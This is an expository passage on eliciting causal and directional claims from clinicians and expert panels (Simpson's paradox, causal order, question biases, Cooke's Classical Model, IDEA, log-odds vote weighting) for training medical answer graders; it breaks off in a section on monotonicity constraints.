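These readings can give opposite answers in real data. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986) reported results for patients with kidney stones, including 350 who had open surgery and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure. A treatment counted as a success if the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 mm after three months. *Confounding*, a post on Léon Bottou's website, splits the results by the size of the stones:

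| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the alternative treatment for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower rate overall. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses this example to introduce the Yule–Simpson paradox, in which an association across a whole population is reversed within every subgroup.

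The doctors' choice of treatment produced the reversal. They tried to reserve open surgery for patients with very large stones, so 77% of the keyhole patients had small stones, compared with 25% of the surgical patients. Small stones are easier to treat with either method, so the bottom row compares mostly easy keyhole cases with mostly hard surgical ones. Similarly, asthma once seemed to protect pneumonia patients in hospital records because doctors had treated asthmatics more intensively.

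One way to estimate the causal effect is to give both treatments the same mix of patients. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) uses the mix in the whole group, which is 51% small stones and 49% large ones:

$$\text{open surgery: } 0.51 \times 0.93 + 0.49 \times 0.73 \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{keyhole: } 0.51 \times 0.87 + 0.49 \times 0.69 \approx 0.78$$

The order of the two success rates has reversed. The calculation assumes that only stone size affected both the choice of treatment and its success. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) warns that we can't fully trust such a conclusion unless we are certain we have included every factor that affects both. According to *Confounding*, the availability of an experienced surgeon could easily be one. Choosing treatments at random would remove this doubt.

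A surgeon who knew all these figures would give different answers to three similar questions:

| Question | Answer | What a model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Among past patients, did those who had open surgery do better than those who had the keyhole procedure? | No, 78% against 83% | Open surgery predicts a lower chance of success when nobody knows the stone size |
| Among past patients with stones of similar size, did those who had open surgery do better? | Yes, for both sizes | Open surgery predicts a higher chance of success for a given stone size |
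| If the hospital gave every patient open surgery, would more treatments succeed than if it gave everyone the keyhole procedure? | Yes, about 83% against 78%, if only stone size affected both choice and success | Choosing open surgery raises the chance of success |

An analyst who mixes up these answers can damage a model even though the surgeon made no mistake. Suppose the analyst takes the "no" from the first question and requires that, for a given stone size, the keyhole procedure never does worse than open surgery. In the data, it does worse for both sizes. Feelders and van der Gaag resolve such conflicts by averaging the conflicting estimates, giving more weight to those based on more patients. Their method would give both treatments a success rate of 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones. The model would then show no difference between the treatments, although open surgery did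 better by about 6 percentage points for small stones and 4 for large ones.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by correctly recording that open surgery is better for a given stone size, then imposing this on a model that has no information about size. The pooled data contradict the claim, so the same averaging gives both treatments 80%. In both cases, the surgeon considered different factors from those in the model.

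### Direct and total effects

Holding everything else fixed can leave out part of a factor's effect, because some of the other factors may be consequences of it. For example, a warning makes an answer longer. Suppose a clinician thinks that a minor warning in itself raises an answer's score by 0.3 points, but that the extra length lowers it by 0.5. The direct effect, with length held fixed, is +0.3, and the total effect, with length allowed to grow, is −0.2, so the two have opposite signs.

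In the earlier claim about warnings, a correct warning is added to an answer and everything else stays the same. Taken literally, that's impossible, because adding a sentence makes the answer longer. The clinician could imagine either a longer answer or one of the same length with something else cut.

The analyst should choose between the direct effect and the total effect according to how training will use the claim. If the model receives length as a separate input and training changes only the input for warnings, the claim has to be about the direct effect. If training compares the original answer with a copy that has an extra sentence, the claim should be about the total effect.

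### Asking for causal order

To decide what to hold fixed, the analyst has to know which factors come before the one in question and which result from it. The obvious approach is to ask experts for a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, recommend asking only for the causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. (An ordering claim is different, because it ranks factors by the size of their effects.)

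Vashishtha and colleagues argue that even an expert who knows everything can't supply the arrows of a causal graph by answering questions about two factors at a time. Suppose smoking causes respiratory disease only by damaging the lungs. Asked whether smoking causes respiratory disease, the expert correctly says yes, and the analyst draws an arrow from smoking to the disease. If lung damage is also in the graph, that arrow is wrong because smoking has no separate effect on the disease. But the order (smoking, lung damage, respiratory disease) is right with or without the extra arrow. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that a perfect expert's answers always give a correct order. They also simulated graphs with six variables and found that one with the correct order could still have as many as 14 wrong arrows.

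The order is also enough to decide what to hold fixed when estimating a total causal effect. The analyst can hold fixed everything that comes before the factor, provided the list includes every cause that the factor and the outcome share. For the kidney stones, this means fixing the size of the stones, which came before the choice of treatment, but not complications from the surgery. For a warning, it means fixing the patient's symptoms but not the length of the answer, which the warning increases. The order doesn't show whether each effect is positive or negative, so the analyst still has to ask.

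Imperfect respondents create another difficulty. They may say that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, and no order fits a loop like that. Vashishtha and colleagues try to prevent loops by asking about three factors at a time:

1. The analyst lists every possible group of three factors. Five factors make ten groups, and each pair appears in three of them.
2. For each group, the respondent draws the causal arrows without making a loop.
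3. For each pair, the analyst takes a majority vote among the groups that contain it. The options are an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow, and a more expensive expert breaks ties.
4. The analyst merges the results, removes the least certain arrows if any loops remain, and reads off the order.

The third factor may remind the respondent of an intermediate step, the ban on loops excludes some wrong answers, and the vote lets occasional mistakes cancel out.

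Vashishtha and colleagues compared questions about pairs of variables with questions about triplets, using 15 people who had undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. The participants worked on four graphs of five to seven variables. Their answers about pairs produced loops in two of the graphs, while their answers about triplets produced none. The variable orders derived from the triplet answers reversed no true arrows in three graphs and an average of 1.33 in the fourth.

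This is weaker support for triplets than it seems. In the two graphs where pairs produced no loops, the pairs also gave a perfect order. When the triplet votes tied, the researchers broke the tie by consulting the true graph, which no real project would have.

With 250 data points, adding the participants' orderings to CaMML, a program that learns causal graphs, reduced the number of backward arrows in three of the four graphs. In the fourth, where the participants had made mistakes, the number rose from 1 to 2.

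On a medical graph with 20 variables, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers about pairs that contained more than 3,000 loops. Its answers about triplets produced none, and the resulting order reversed only one arrow. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but it answered both kinds of question, so the difference came from the method. However, 20 variables make 1,140 triplets, far too many to ask a clinician about. For large graphs, Vashishtha and colleagues suggest using only a fixed number of triplets for each pair.

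For a grader with a handful of factors, an analyst could fix the reading of a direction claim as follows:

1. Decide whether the model will predict from cases as they are, or whether somebody will act on its output. For prediction, ask the respondent to compare existing cases. For action, describe a change that somebody makes.
2. List the other factors, and ask which come before the factor in question and which result from it.
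3. Tell the respondent to hold the earlier factors fixed, and say whether the later ones may change.
4. Show two examples that differ in this way, and have the respondent describe the difference before giving a direction.

### Range, exceptions and possible answers

A factor's effect may keep the same direction over only part of the factor's range. For example, the first correct warning in an answer probably helps, but the tenth may make the important one harder to notice. The answer can also depend on the scale of the question. In *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018), Wilkerson and Smith discuss an example about food insecurity in the United States, where the causes that matter for a neighbourhood may be very different from those that matter for a single household. The analyst should therefore say which cases and amounts the question covers.

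Exceptions need to be recorded separately. In an ordinary qualitative network, an influence that is positive in some contexts and negative in others gets the sign "?", which does not show its direction. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) adds a sign that holds only in the current situation, and an expert can supply it directly. Feelders and van der Gaag let the expert attach signs to contexts in advance, which is much more useful than a "?". For example, a clinician could say that advice to call an ambulance raises the grade when the symptoms suggest an emergency and lowers it when the patient has mild sunburn.

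Asking in the abstract whether an effect depends on other factors may not work well. In *Formalising theories of change as Bayesian causal models and eliciting expert priors*, Juden describes work with two teams evaluating a farming and nutrition project in India and an anti-poverty project in Uganda. Juden asked the experts whether any effect could be negative as well as positive, and whether effects interacted. The experts then estimated the probability of each outcome for every combination of its causes. Their estimates generally agreed with their earlier answers about directions but not with those about interactions. A key reason the Ugandan project had many components was that they would strengthen one another, but the experts' estimates implied no such effect.

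It's probably better to ask about concrete cases, such as which kind of patient a warning would be most likely to make an answer worse for. Helsper, van der Gaag and Groenendaal (2004) designed an efficient procedure for collecting qualitative features, based on an analysis of which combinations of features are possible, and tried it in the medical care of newborns.

The answer choices also affect what the analyst learns. If "raises" and "lowers" are the only choices, a clinician who has no idea will have to guess, and the analyst won't be able to tell the guess from knowledge. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure". About half of the questions had only two options, which greatly inflates estimates of what people know.

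"No effect" and "don't know" should be separate answers, because training has to treat them differently. "No effect" is an invariance claim, which requires two grades to be equal. "Don't know" imposes no requirement, so the model can learn the direction from labels or preferences. The analyst also has to distinguish "raises" from "never lowers", since "never lowers" includes the case where a factor makes no difference.

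### Which edits an invariance claim covers

Experts tend to explain the links in a causal graph but not the missing ones, so Wilkerson and Smith turn missing links into ordinary questions. For example, if we already know how food-insecure a neighbourhood is, would knowing its disposable income help us predict long-term health any better? They note that a similar question about income and government benefits might make an expert realize that income determines eligibility, so the graph needs another arrow.

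These questions are about which information helps to predict a grade, but an invariance claim is about whether an edit changes it. A patient's name may help to predict the grade if some names are more common among older patients, who ask about more serious conditions. Even so, changing the name should not change the grade. To check the claim, the analyst should ask whether replacing the name would change the correct grade.

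Even then, the clinician and the analyst may have different replacements in mind. Changing Maria to John also changes the patient's apparent sex, which matters if the question is about pregnancy, and a name like "Baby Jones" suggests an age. Replacing the name in the question but not in the answer makes the answer address the wrong person. The analyst should write down which words may change, what may replace them and which other words have to change to match. The grader's rule might be: "Replace the patient's first name, wherever it occurs in the question and the answer, with another that suggests the same sex and age." If the hospital also wants the grader to ignore sex in some questions, it should state that as a separate claim and specify the questions.

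It also helps to show the clinician a few edited pairs, including awkward ones, and ask which edits should change the grade.

### Biases that questions introduce

Even a precise question can push people towards a particular answer. Most of the evidence for this concerns numerical estimates, so some of it applies to structural claims only by analogy.

People who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people with higher starting values gave higher estimates. An analyst who wants a number should therefore avoid suggesting one. A question about direction has no number to anchor on, but a draft ranking could have a similar effect. A clinician asked to correct the analyst's ranking of faults may leave most of it unchanged, so it's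 safer to list the faults in random order and let the clinician rank them.

People also overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, a tendency psychologists call availability. Falconer and colleagues give the example of an expert who overestimates the risk of blood clots from a new drug after recently seeing a patient develop them. Availability could plausibly also affect beliefs about the direction of an effect. For example, one memorable patient might convince a clinician that a certain kind of warning does harm.

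A possible remedy is to ask people why the opposite of their answer might be true. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2009 study by Herzog and Hertwig in which people made a second estimate after imagining that their first was wrong. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than the average when people estimated twice without this step. Answers like "raises" and "lowers" can't be averaged, but a clinician who thinks about the opposite case may find an exception or change their mind.

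"Does a warning raise the grade?" is a leading question because it mentions only one direction. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Williams and Mandel, which found that people judged probabilities more accurately when the question named both possibilities, as in "How likely is x rather than not-x?" For a claim about direction, the question can ask whether the warning raises or lowers the grade.

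Naming both directions also guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In survey experiments published in 2023, Hill and Roberts randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. They found that the tendency to answer "yes" or "true" could increase the apparent prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by 50% or more. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* later traced one pattern in Hill and Roberts's data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Clinicians who take the task seriously may be less prone to this bias, but it is still a risk for structural claims because they are easy to phrase as statements to agree with. If a yes-or-no format is unavoidable, half the respondents should get the opposite statement.

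The order of questions seems to matter less than the designers of many protocols assume, at least when the answers are numbers. In some protocols, people give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, so that they don't anchor on the best estimate. Mandel and colleagues compared the two orders in three experiments with 550 people. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of best estimates in eight of nine comparisons, although combining the experiments suggested a small benefit from asking for the lowest and highest values first. They didn't study whether one question affects the answer to the next. A clinician who has just discussed five missed emergencies might well give warnings more weight. An analyst can reduce this risk by shuffling the questions for each respondent. Long sessions also tire people, so Falconer and colleagues recommend dividing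 complicated tasks into parts.

Asking for an interval in four steps can reduce overconfidence. The usual three-step format fixes a confidence level, such as 80%, and asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The four-step format asks for a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, then asks how confident the respondent is that the truth lies between the limits. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step format with 79 experts in health and ecology. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but better than in earlier studies. In the two studies relevant to the comparison, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by about 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-step format, with a plausible range from almost zero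 to 1.18.

Because respondents choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the intervals before comparing them. Suppose a clinician says that a warning changes the grade by 0 to 2 points, with a best guess of 1 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives about −0.33 to 2.33. Mandel and colleagues used the same method, and their participants' 80% intervals contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time.

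The format doesn't directly fit a claim about direction, because "up" has no lower or upper limit. An interval for the average effect wouldn't be enough, since a warning could raise grades on average and still lower many of them. The analyst can instead ask how many answers out of 100 would be exceptions, to express the claim's reliability as a number. It is an open question whether the format also reduces overconfidence about exceptions.

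### Repairing a question

An analyst might begin with this:

> Do you agree that warnings make an answer better?

The question invites agreement and mentions only one direction. It doesn't specify the kind of warning, the kind of patient or what happens to the length of the answer, and it could be about answers that already contain warnings or about adding one. This version fixes those problems:

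> A patient describes symptoms that could be an emergency, and the answer contains no warning. Someone adds one correct sentence about when to call an ambulance and changes nothing else, so the answer becomes one sentence longer. Should its grade for patient safety go up, go down or stay the same? You can also say "it depends" or "I don't know". If it depends, please describe a case of each kind. Imagine 100 different answers like this one. Realistically, what is the smallest number whose grade should go down because of the new sentence? What is the largest number? What is your best guess? How confident are you, from 0 to 100%, that the true number lies between your smallest and largest?

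## Scoring and combining the answers of several people

Suppose an analyst asks ten clinicians the repaired question about warnings. Seven say the grade should go up, two say it should go down and one doesn't know. Counting votes could mislead the analyst, because the seven may all have followed a senior colleague and the two may know more about the subject than everyone else. Researchers have developed several protocols for questioning groups, which differ in how they handle group pressure and unequal skill.

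### Four protocols

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocols most used in healthcare. In one of them, Delphi, each person answers alone, the analyst sends everyone a summary of the answers, and each person may then revise their own. The analyst repeats this until the answers converge. Because the participants never meet, a senior colleague can't dominate the discussion, but people may still drift towards the majority without learning anything, and Delphi doesn't measure the participants' skill. Analysts also disagree about when to stop, and have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this disagreement by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

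In the Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, a facilitator first questions each expert separately and then brings the experts together to discuss their differences. The group has to agree on one probability distribution. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. A knowledgeable expert can persuade the others with a good argument, but a forceful expert may persuade them without one, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can also make the final distribution too narrow.

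IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each person investigates the question and gives a private answer.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the group discusses the evidence and what the question means.
3. Each person gives a second private estimate.
4. The analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

People don't have to agree with one another, which removes one source of pressure. The analyst can also give more weight to those who have done well on seed questions.

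In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer seed questions alongside the questions of interest, usually without discussing either. The analyst weights each expert by their performance on the seed questions, and an expert who does badly can get no weight. This directly addresses unequal skill, but suitable seed questions can be hard to find, and Soares and colleagues point out that the weights may favour experts who are well informed but biased.

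It isn't clear which protocol works best. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the protocols properly. They report that five to 12 people are usually enough for an equally weighted average. Smaller groups are sensitive to one odd answer, and further members add little.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried IDEA on questions whose answers would become known within months. They asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, using the four-step format. They then divided the participants at random into eight groups, which discussed their answers by email. 58 stayed for the second round, leaving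 five to nine in each group. The researchers could score every quantity except the number of stranded turtles, because the method for counting them changed during the study.

They measured accuracy with an error score that puts all the questions on a common scale, with lower scores being better:

| | Median individual | Median group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Second round | 0.035 | 0.027 |

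Before any discussion, averaging cut the error by about a quarter. The second round cut the groups' error by about another sixth. The share of true values inside the groups' 80% ranges rose from 69% to 77%.

When people changed a best estimate, they typically improved it about two-thirds of the time. Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes. One participant predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, noticed the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. However, the study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so people might have improved just by thinking again.

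Combining all 58 people's answers gave no better results than a typical small group. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy. Reputation also gave little basis for weighting people's answers. Participants recommended men as experts more than twice as often as women, but the men's 80% ranges typically contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's.

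### Cooke's scores

In the Classical Model, an expert typically gives three numbers for each quantity. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ seed questions, the analyst works out the share $s_i$ of true values that fell in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the mismatch $D$ and the calibration score as

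$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{Cal} = \Pr(\chi^2_3 \ge D)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $D$ approximately follows this distribution if the expert's probabilities are right, so the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance.

Suppose two clinicians each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 times in the first clinician's four intervals, which is close to what the clinician's probabilities imply, so the calibration score is 0.68. The second clinician's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six true values fall outside this clinician's ranges when only one should have, so the score is about 0.002.

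An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information:

$$\text{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int f_n(x)\ln\frac{f_n(x)}{g_n(x)}\,dx$$

For question $n$, $f_n$ is a distribution fitted to the expert's three numbers, and $g_n$ is a spread-out background distribution that is the same for every expert. The score rises as the expert's distribution becomes more concentrated. The expert's weight is

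$$w = \begin{cases}\text{Cal}\times\text{Inf} & \text{if Cal} \ge \alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The analyst chooses the cut-off $\alpha$ that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. Calibration varies much more than information, so it largely determines the weights. Giving narrow ranges would not make up for the second clinician's poor calibration.

The analyst then averages the experts' distributions rather than their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

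### Do performance weights help?

Experts' judgments are often poorly calibrated and need correction. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) examined 33 applications of the Classical Model from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. They rated each combined distribution by the product of its calibration and information scores, and performance weights scored higher in all but one study. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights.

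In a fairer test, the weights were set using 80% of the seed questions and the result was scored on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, but their typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of about 3.4 to about 1.4.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. Their advantage came from narrower distributions. Their calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

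Other researchers have found less of an advantage. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 earlier studies, and performance weights did better in only nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

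The example shows that the bias is real, but not how much of the disagreement it explains. Colson and Cooke also report large unexplained differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and the published ones. However, Cooke co-wrote both of the large favourable analyses, which use Cooke's own scores to evaluate the method. Performance weights probably help on average, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

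Experts may also score well by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts in a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If skill made no difference, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration was above the median for the shuffled panels. They estimated that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others on the seed questions, though it is still an assumption that they are also better on the questions of interest.

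### Weighting claims by their log-odds

These protocols were designed to elicit numbers, and the evidence above doesn't cover the changes needed to use them for structural claims. Much of IDEA carries over easily. Clinicians can say privately whether a warning raises or lowers the grade, discuss which cases they had in mind, and answer again. But if they split evenly between "raises" and "lowers", averaging their answers to "no effect" would give a claim that none of them made.

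Cooke's scores can't be used here because they require ranges. A simpler approach is to ask respondents about seed claims, such as directions already established by trials, and estimate the share $p_i$ that respondent $i$ gets right. We assume for now that the truth is either "raises" or "lowers", that both are equally likely beforehand, that respondents make their errors independently, and that each respondent is equally accurate whichever answer is true.

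If respondent $i$ says "raises", that answer has probability $p_i$ when the claim is true and $1-p_i$ when it is false. It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "raises" by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. An answer of "lowers" divides the odds by the same amount. Let $a_i$ be $+1$ for "raises" and $-1$ for "lowers". Multiplying the factors together and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{raises}\mid\text{answers})}{\Pr(\text{lowers}\mid\text{answers})} = \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

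Each respondent's weight is the log-odds that they are right, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is their accuracy. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and an answer of "don't know" also adds nothing. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90% give weights of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. If one direction is more likely before anyone answers, the analyst adds its prior log-odds to the sum.

When everyone is equally accurate, the formula reduces to a majority vote. Suppose five people are each right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

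$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Five moderately reliable people can therefore do clearly better than any one of them.

One accurate person can outweigh a less accurate majority. If one person with 90% accuracy says "raises" and five people with 60% accuracy say "lowers", the weights are 2.20 for "raises" and 5 × 0.41, or about 2.03, for "lowers". "Raises" wins narrowly, with a probability of 54%. A sixth person with 60% accuracy who said "lowers" would reverse the result. If the original six had all said "raises", its probability would have been nearly 99%.

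Ordering claims also need to be checked for cycles. Suppose three clinicians rank three faults, from worst to least bad, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking fits all three majorities. The analyst could fit a single score to each fault, as the Bradley-Terry model does for outputs, but here the scores would be equal. It would be more honest to leave these faults unranked.

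### Twenty seed questions are not many

The log-odds formula requires each person's accuracy, which a short test measures badly. Someone who is right 70% of the time will typically get 14 of 20 seed claims right. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has about a 6% chance of doing at least as well, so in a group of 17 such people, on average one would get at least 14 right.

A score of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48% to 85%, and so with weights from slightly below 0 to about 1.8. If the analyst requires a score that someone guessing at random would reach less than 5% of the time, the pass mark is 15, and a person with 70% accuracy passes only 42% of the time. With about 40 seed claims, that person would pass a similar test about 80% of the time.

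Cooke's studies often used only about ten seed questions, but their experts gave three numbers for each, and the test was meant to detect large failures of calibration. A right-or-wrong answer to a direction claim provides much less information.

Short tests can also produce absurd weights. Someone who gets all 20 seed claims right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. One remedy is to pull each person's result towards the group average. Suppose people like these usually get 65% right, and the analyst treats that as worth another 20 questions, 13 of them correct. The estimates become:

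| Seed claims right | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 82.5% | 1.55 |

With only a few seed claims, the adjusted weights will be close to equal, so a plain majority vote is probably good enough.

The seed claims should include similar numbers of positive and negative effects, so that nobody can score well by always answering "raises". They should come from the same subject as the real questions, and respondents shouldn't already know the results. Choosing such claims takes real work; Cooke and colleagues say that in a recent study of ice sheets, agreeing on the seed questions took longer than generating them.

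### Shared errors

The figures for groups assume that people make mistakes independently, but clinicians who trained from the same textbooks often won't. Suppose five clinicians are each right 70% of the time, but on half the claims they all repeat one textbook's answer. Their majority is then right 77% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their mistakes were independent.

The error in the analyst's confidence is much larger. When five people who are each right 70% of the time answer independently and all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If they share the textbook, their unanimous answers are right only 74% of the time, but an analyst who adds up their log-odds will still be 98.6% confident in them.

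More respondents won't necessarily solve this. Suppose four-fifths of the claims are straightforward and the rest are misleading, and each person gets 80% of the straightforward ones right but only 30% of the misleading ones. Each person is then right on 70% of the claims overall. A majority of five is right on about 79%, and a very large crowd on about 80%, because it gets nearly all the straightforward claims right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. The crowd of online workers who ranked DellaVigna and Pope's treatments so well evidently made errors that mostly cancelled out, but nobody can assume that in advance.

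Discussion creates the same difficulty. A clinician who changes an answer after hearing a colleague's argument may well be more accurate, but the two answers no longer count as separate evidence. The analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers and not treat second-round agreement as independent confirmation. It also helps to recruit people with different training and ask for their reasons. If five people cite the same trial, they have provided one piece of evidence, though their agreement gives some reassurance that they read the trial correctly.

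The analyst can also use the seed claims to check for shared errors. If the group's unanimous answers to seed claims are right 75% of the time, the analyst should assume its other unanimous answers are right roughly as often, whatever the formula gives. Few groups will produce enough unanimous seed answers for a precise estimate, but even a rough one can expose a large problem.

### Crowds and causal structure

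*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting causal knowledge from many people who each know only part of a system. For example, a lung specialist may know exactly how smoking affects the lungs but nothing about the risk of tuberculosis after travel. A general practitioner may have a less certain view of both. The analyst asks many small questions and assembles the answers into a causal graph, instead of asking any one person for the complete graph.

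Respondents can either say whether one variable directly affects another, or rate from −10 to 10 how strongly they believe that one comes before the other in a causal chain, directly or through other variables. Lin and colleagues expect questions about order to work better with imperfect respondents, while questions about direct links give more detail.

They also describe two ways to combine the answers. The analyst can build a graph for each person and then merge the graphs, which is simple but discards information about how sure each person was. The analyst can instead fit one statistical model to all the answers, with separate estimates of how reliable each person is and how hard each question is. This makes better use of people who answer only a few questions, but it takes more computation.

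In a small trial, 20 people answered questions about a standard test network with eight variables related to lung disease. Their confidence varied widely from person to person, and they disagreed far more on some questions than on others. This supports modelling people and questions separately, but it doesn't show that a crowd can recover the right network.

The researchers also simulated one good expert, three moderate ones and one poor one, who compared pairs of variables in a 37-variable network. Weighting the experts by accuracy recovered the causal order more clearly than a simple average did. In a real project, the analyst would first have to find out which experts were accurate.

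A statistical model can estimate each person's reliability without seed questions by checking who tends to agree with whom. This is risky when people share errors, because anyone who rejects a popular mistake will look unreliable. Lin and colleagues suggest that people with false beliefs often answer related questions inconsistently, and that language models can provide an additional check. But people can hold a false belief consistently, and language models can share it, as they did in Li and colleagues' study. A modest set of seed questions would therefore still be worth having.

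### When people disagree about values

The methods so far assume that the question has a right answer. Hanea and colleagues recommend keeping facts and values apart as far as possible, and their advice on questioning experts covers only facts. For a question of value, there are no seed questions with known answers, so $p_i$ has no meaning and the log-odds formula doesn't apply. A clinician's high score on medical facts also doesn't justify giving them a larger say in what the hospital should care about.

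Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten clinicians discuss whether an answer should state a poor prognosis bluntly. Six would raise a blunt answer's grade by 2 points because they think patients should know the truth, and four would lower it by 2 because they think patients should choose when to hear it. The average is a rise of 0.4 points, a position none of them holds. A reward model trained on their pooled preferences would hide the disagreement too, since it gives each answer a single score.

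The analyst should first check whether the clinicians really disagree about values or just expect different effects on patients. If the division remains, the analyst should report the six-to-four split to the hospital. The clinicians might still accept a narrower claim, such as that a blunt prognosis raises the grade when the patient has asked for one and lowers it otherwise. If they can't agree on that, the hospital should decide whether to choose a rule and take responsibility for it or leave bluntness out of the claims.

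## Training a model on directions and orderings

Once the clinicians have settled on a claim, such as "adding a correct warning never lowers the grade", the analyst has to decide how strictly to enforce it. A hard constraint guarantees that the trained model satisfies the claim, while a soft constraint adds a penalty for violations, which enough conflicting data can outweigh. The choice depends mostly on how sure the analyst is of the claim, and partly on the kind of model.

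### What a direction means when grades vary

Clinicians don't all give the same answer the same grade, so a grader may predict a probability for each possible grade. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005, online since 2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, define a direction claim for this case using first-order stochastic dominance. Write $F(y)$ for the probability of a grade of $y$ or lower. One distribution dominates another if it never gives more probability to the low end:

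$$P_1 \succeq P_2 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad F_1(y)\le F_2(y)\ \text{ for every } y$$

Suppose there are only three grades, and an answer can contain up to two correct warnings:

| Correct warnings | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The claim that warnings raise the grade puts four inequalities on this table:

$$P(\text{low}\mid 0)\ge P(\text{low}\mid 1)\ge P(\text{low}\mid 2)$$

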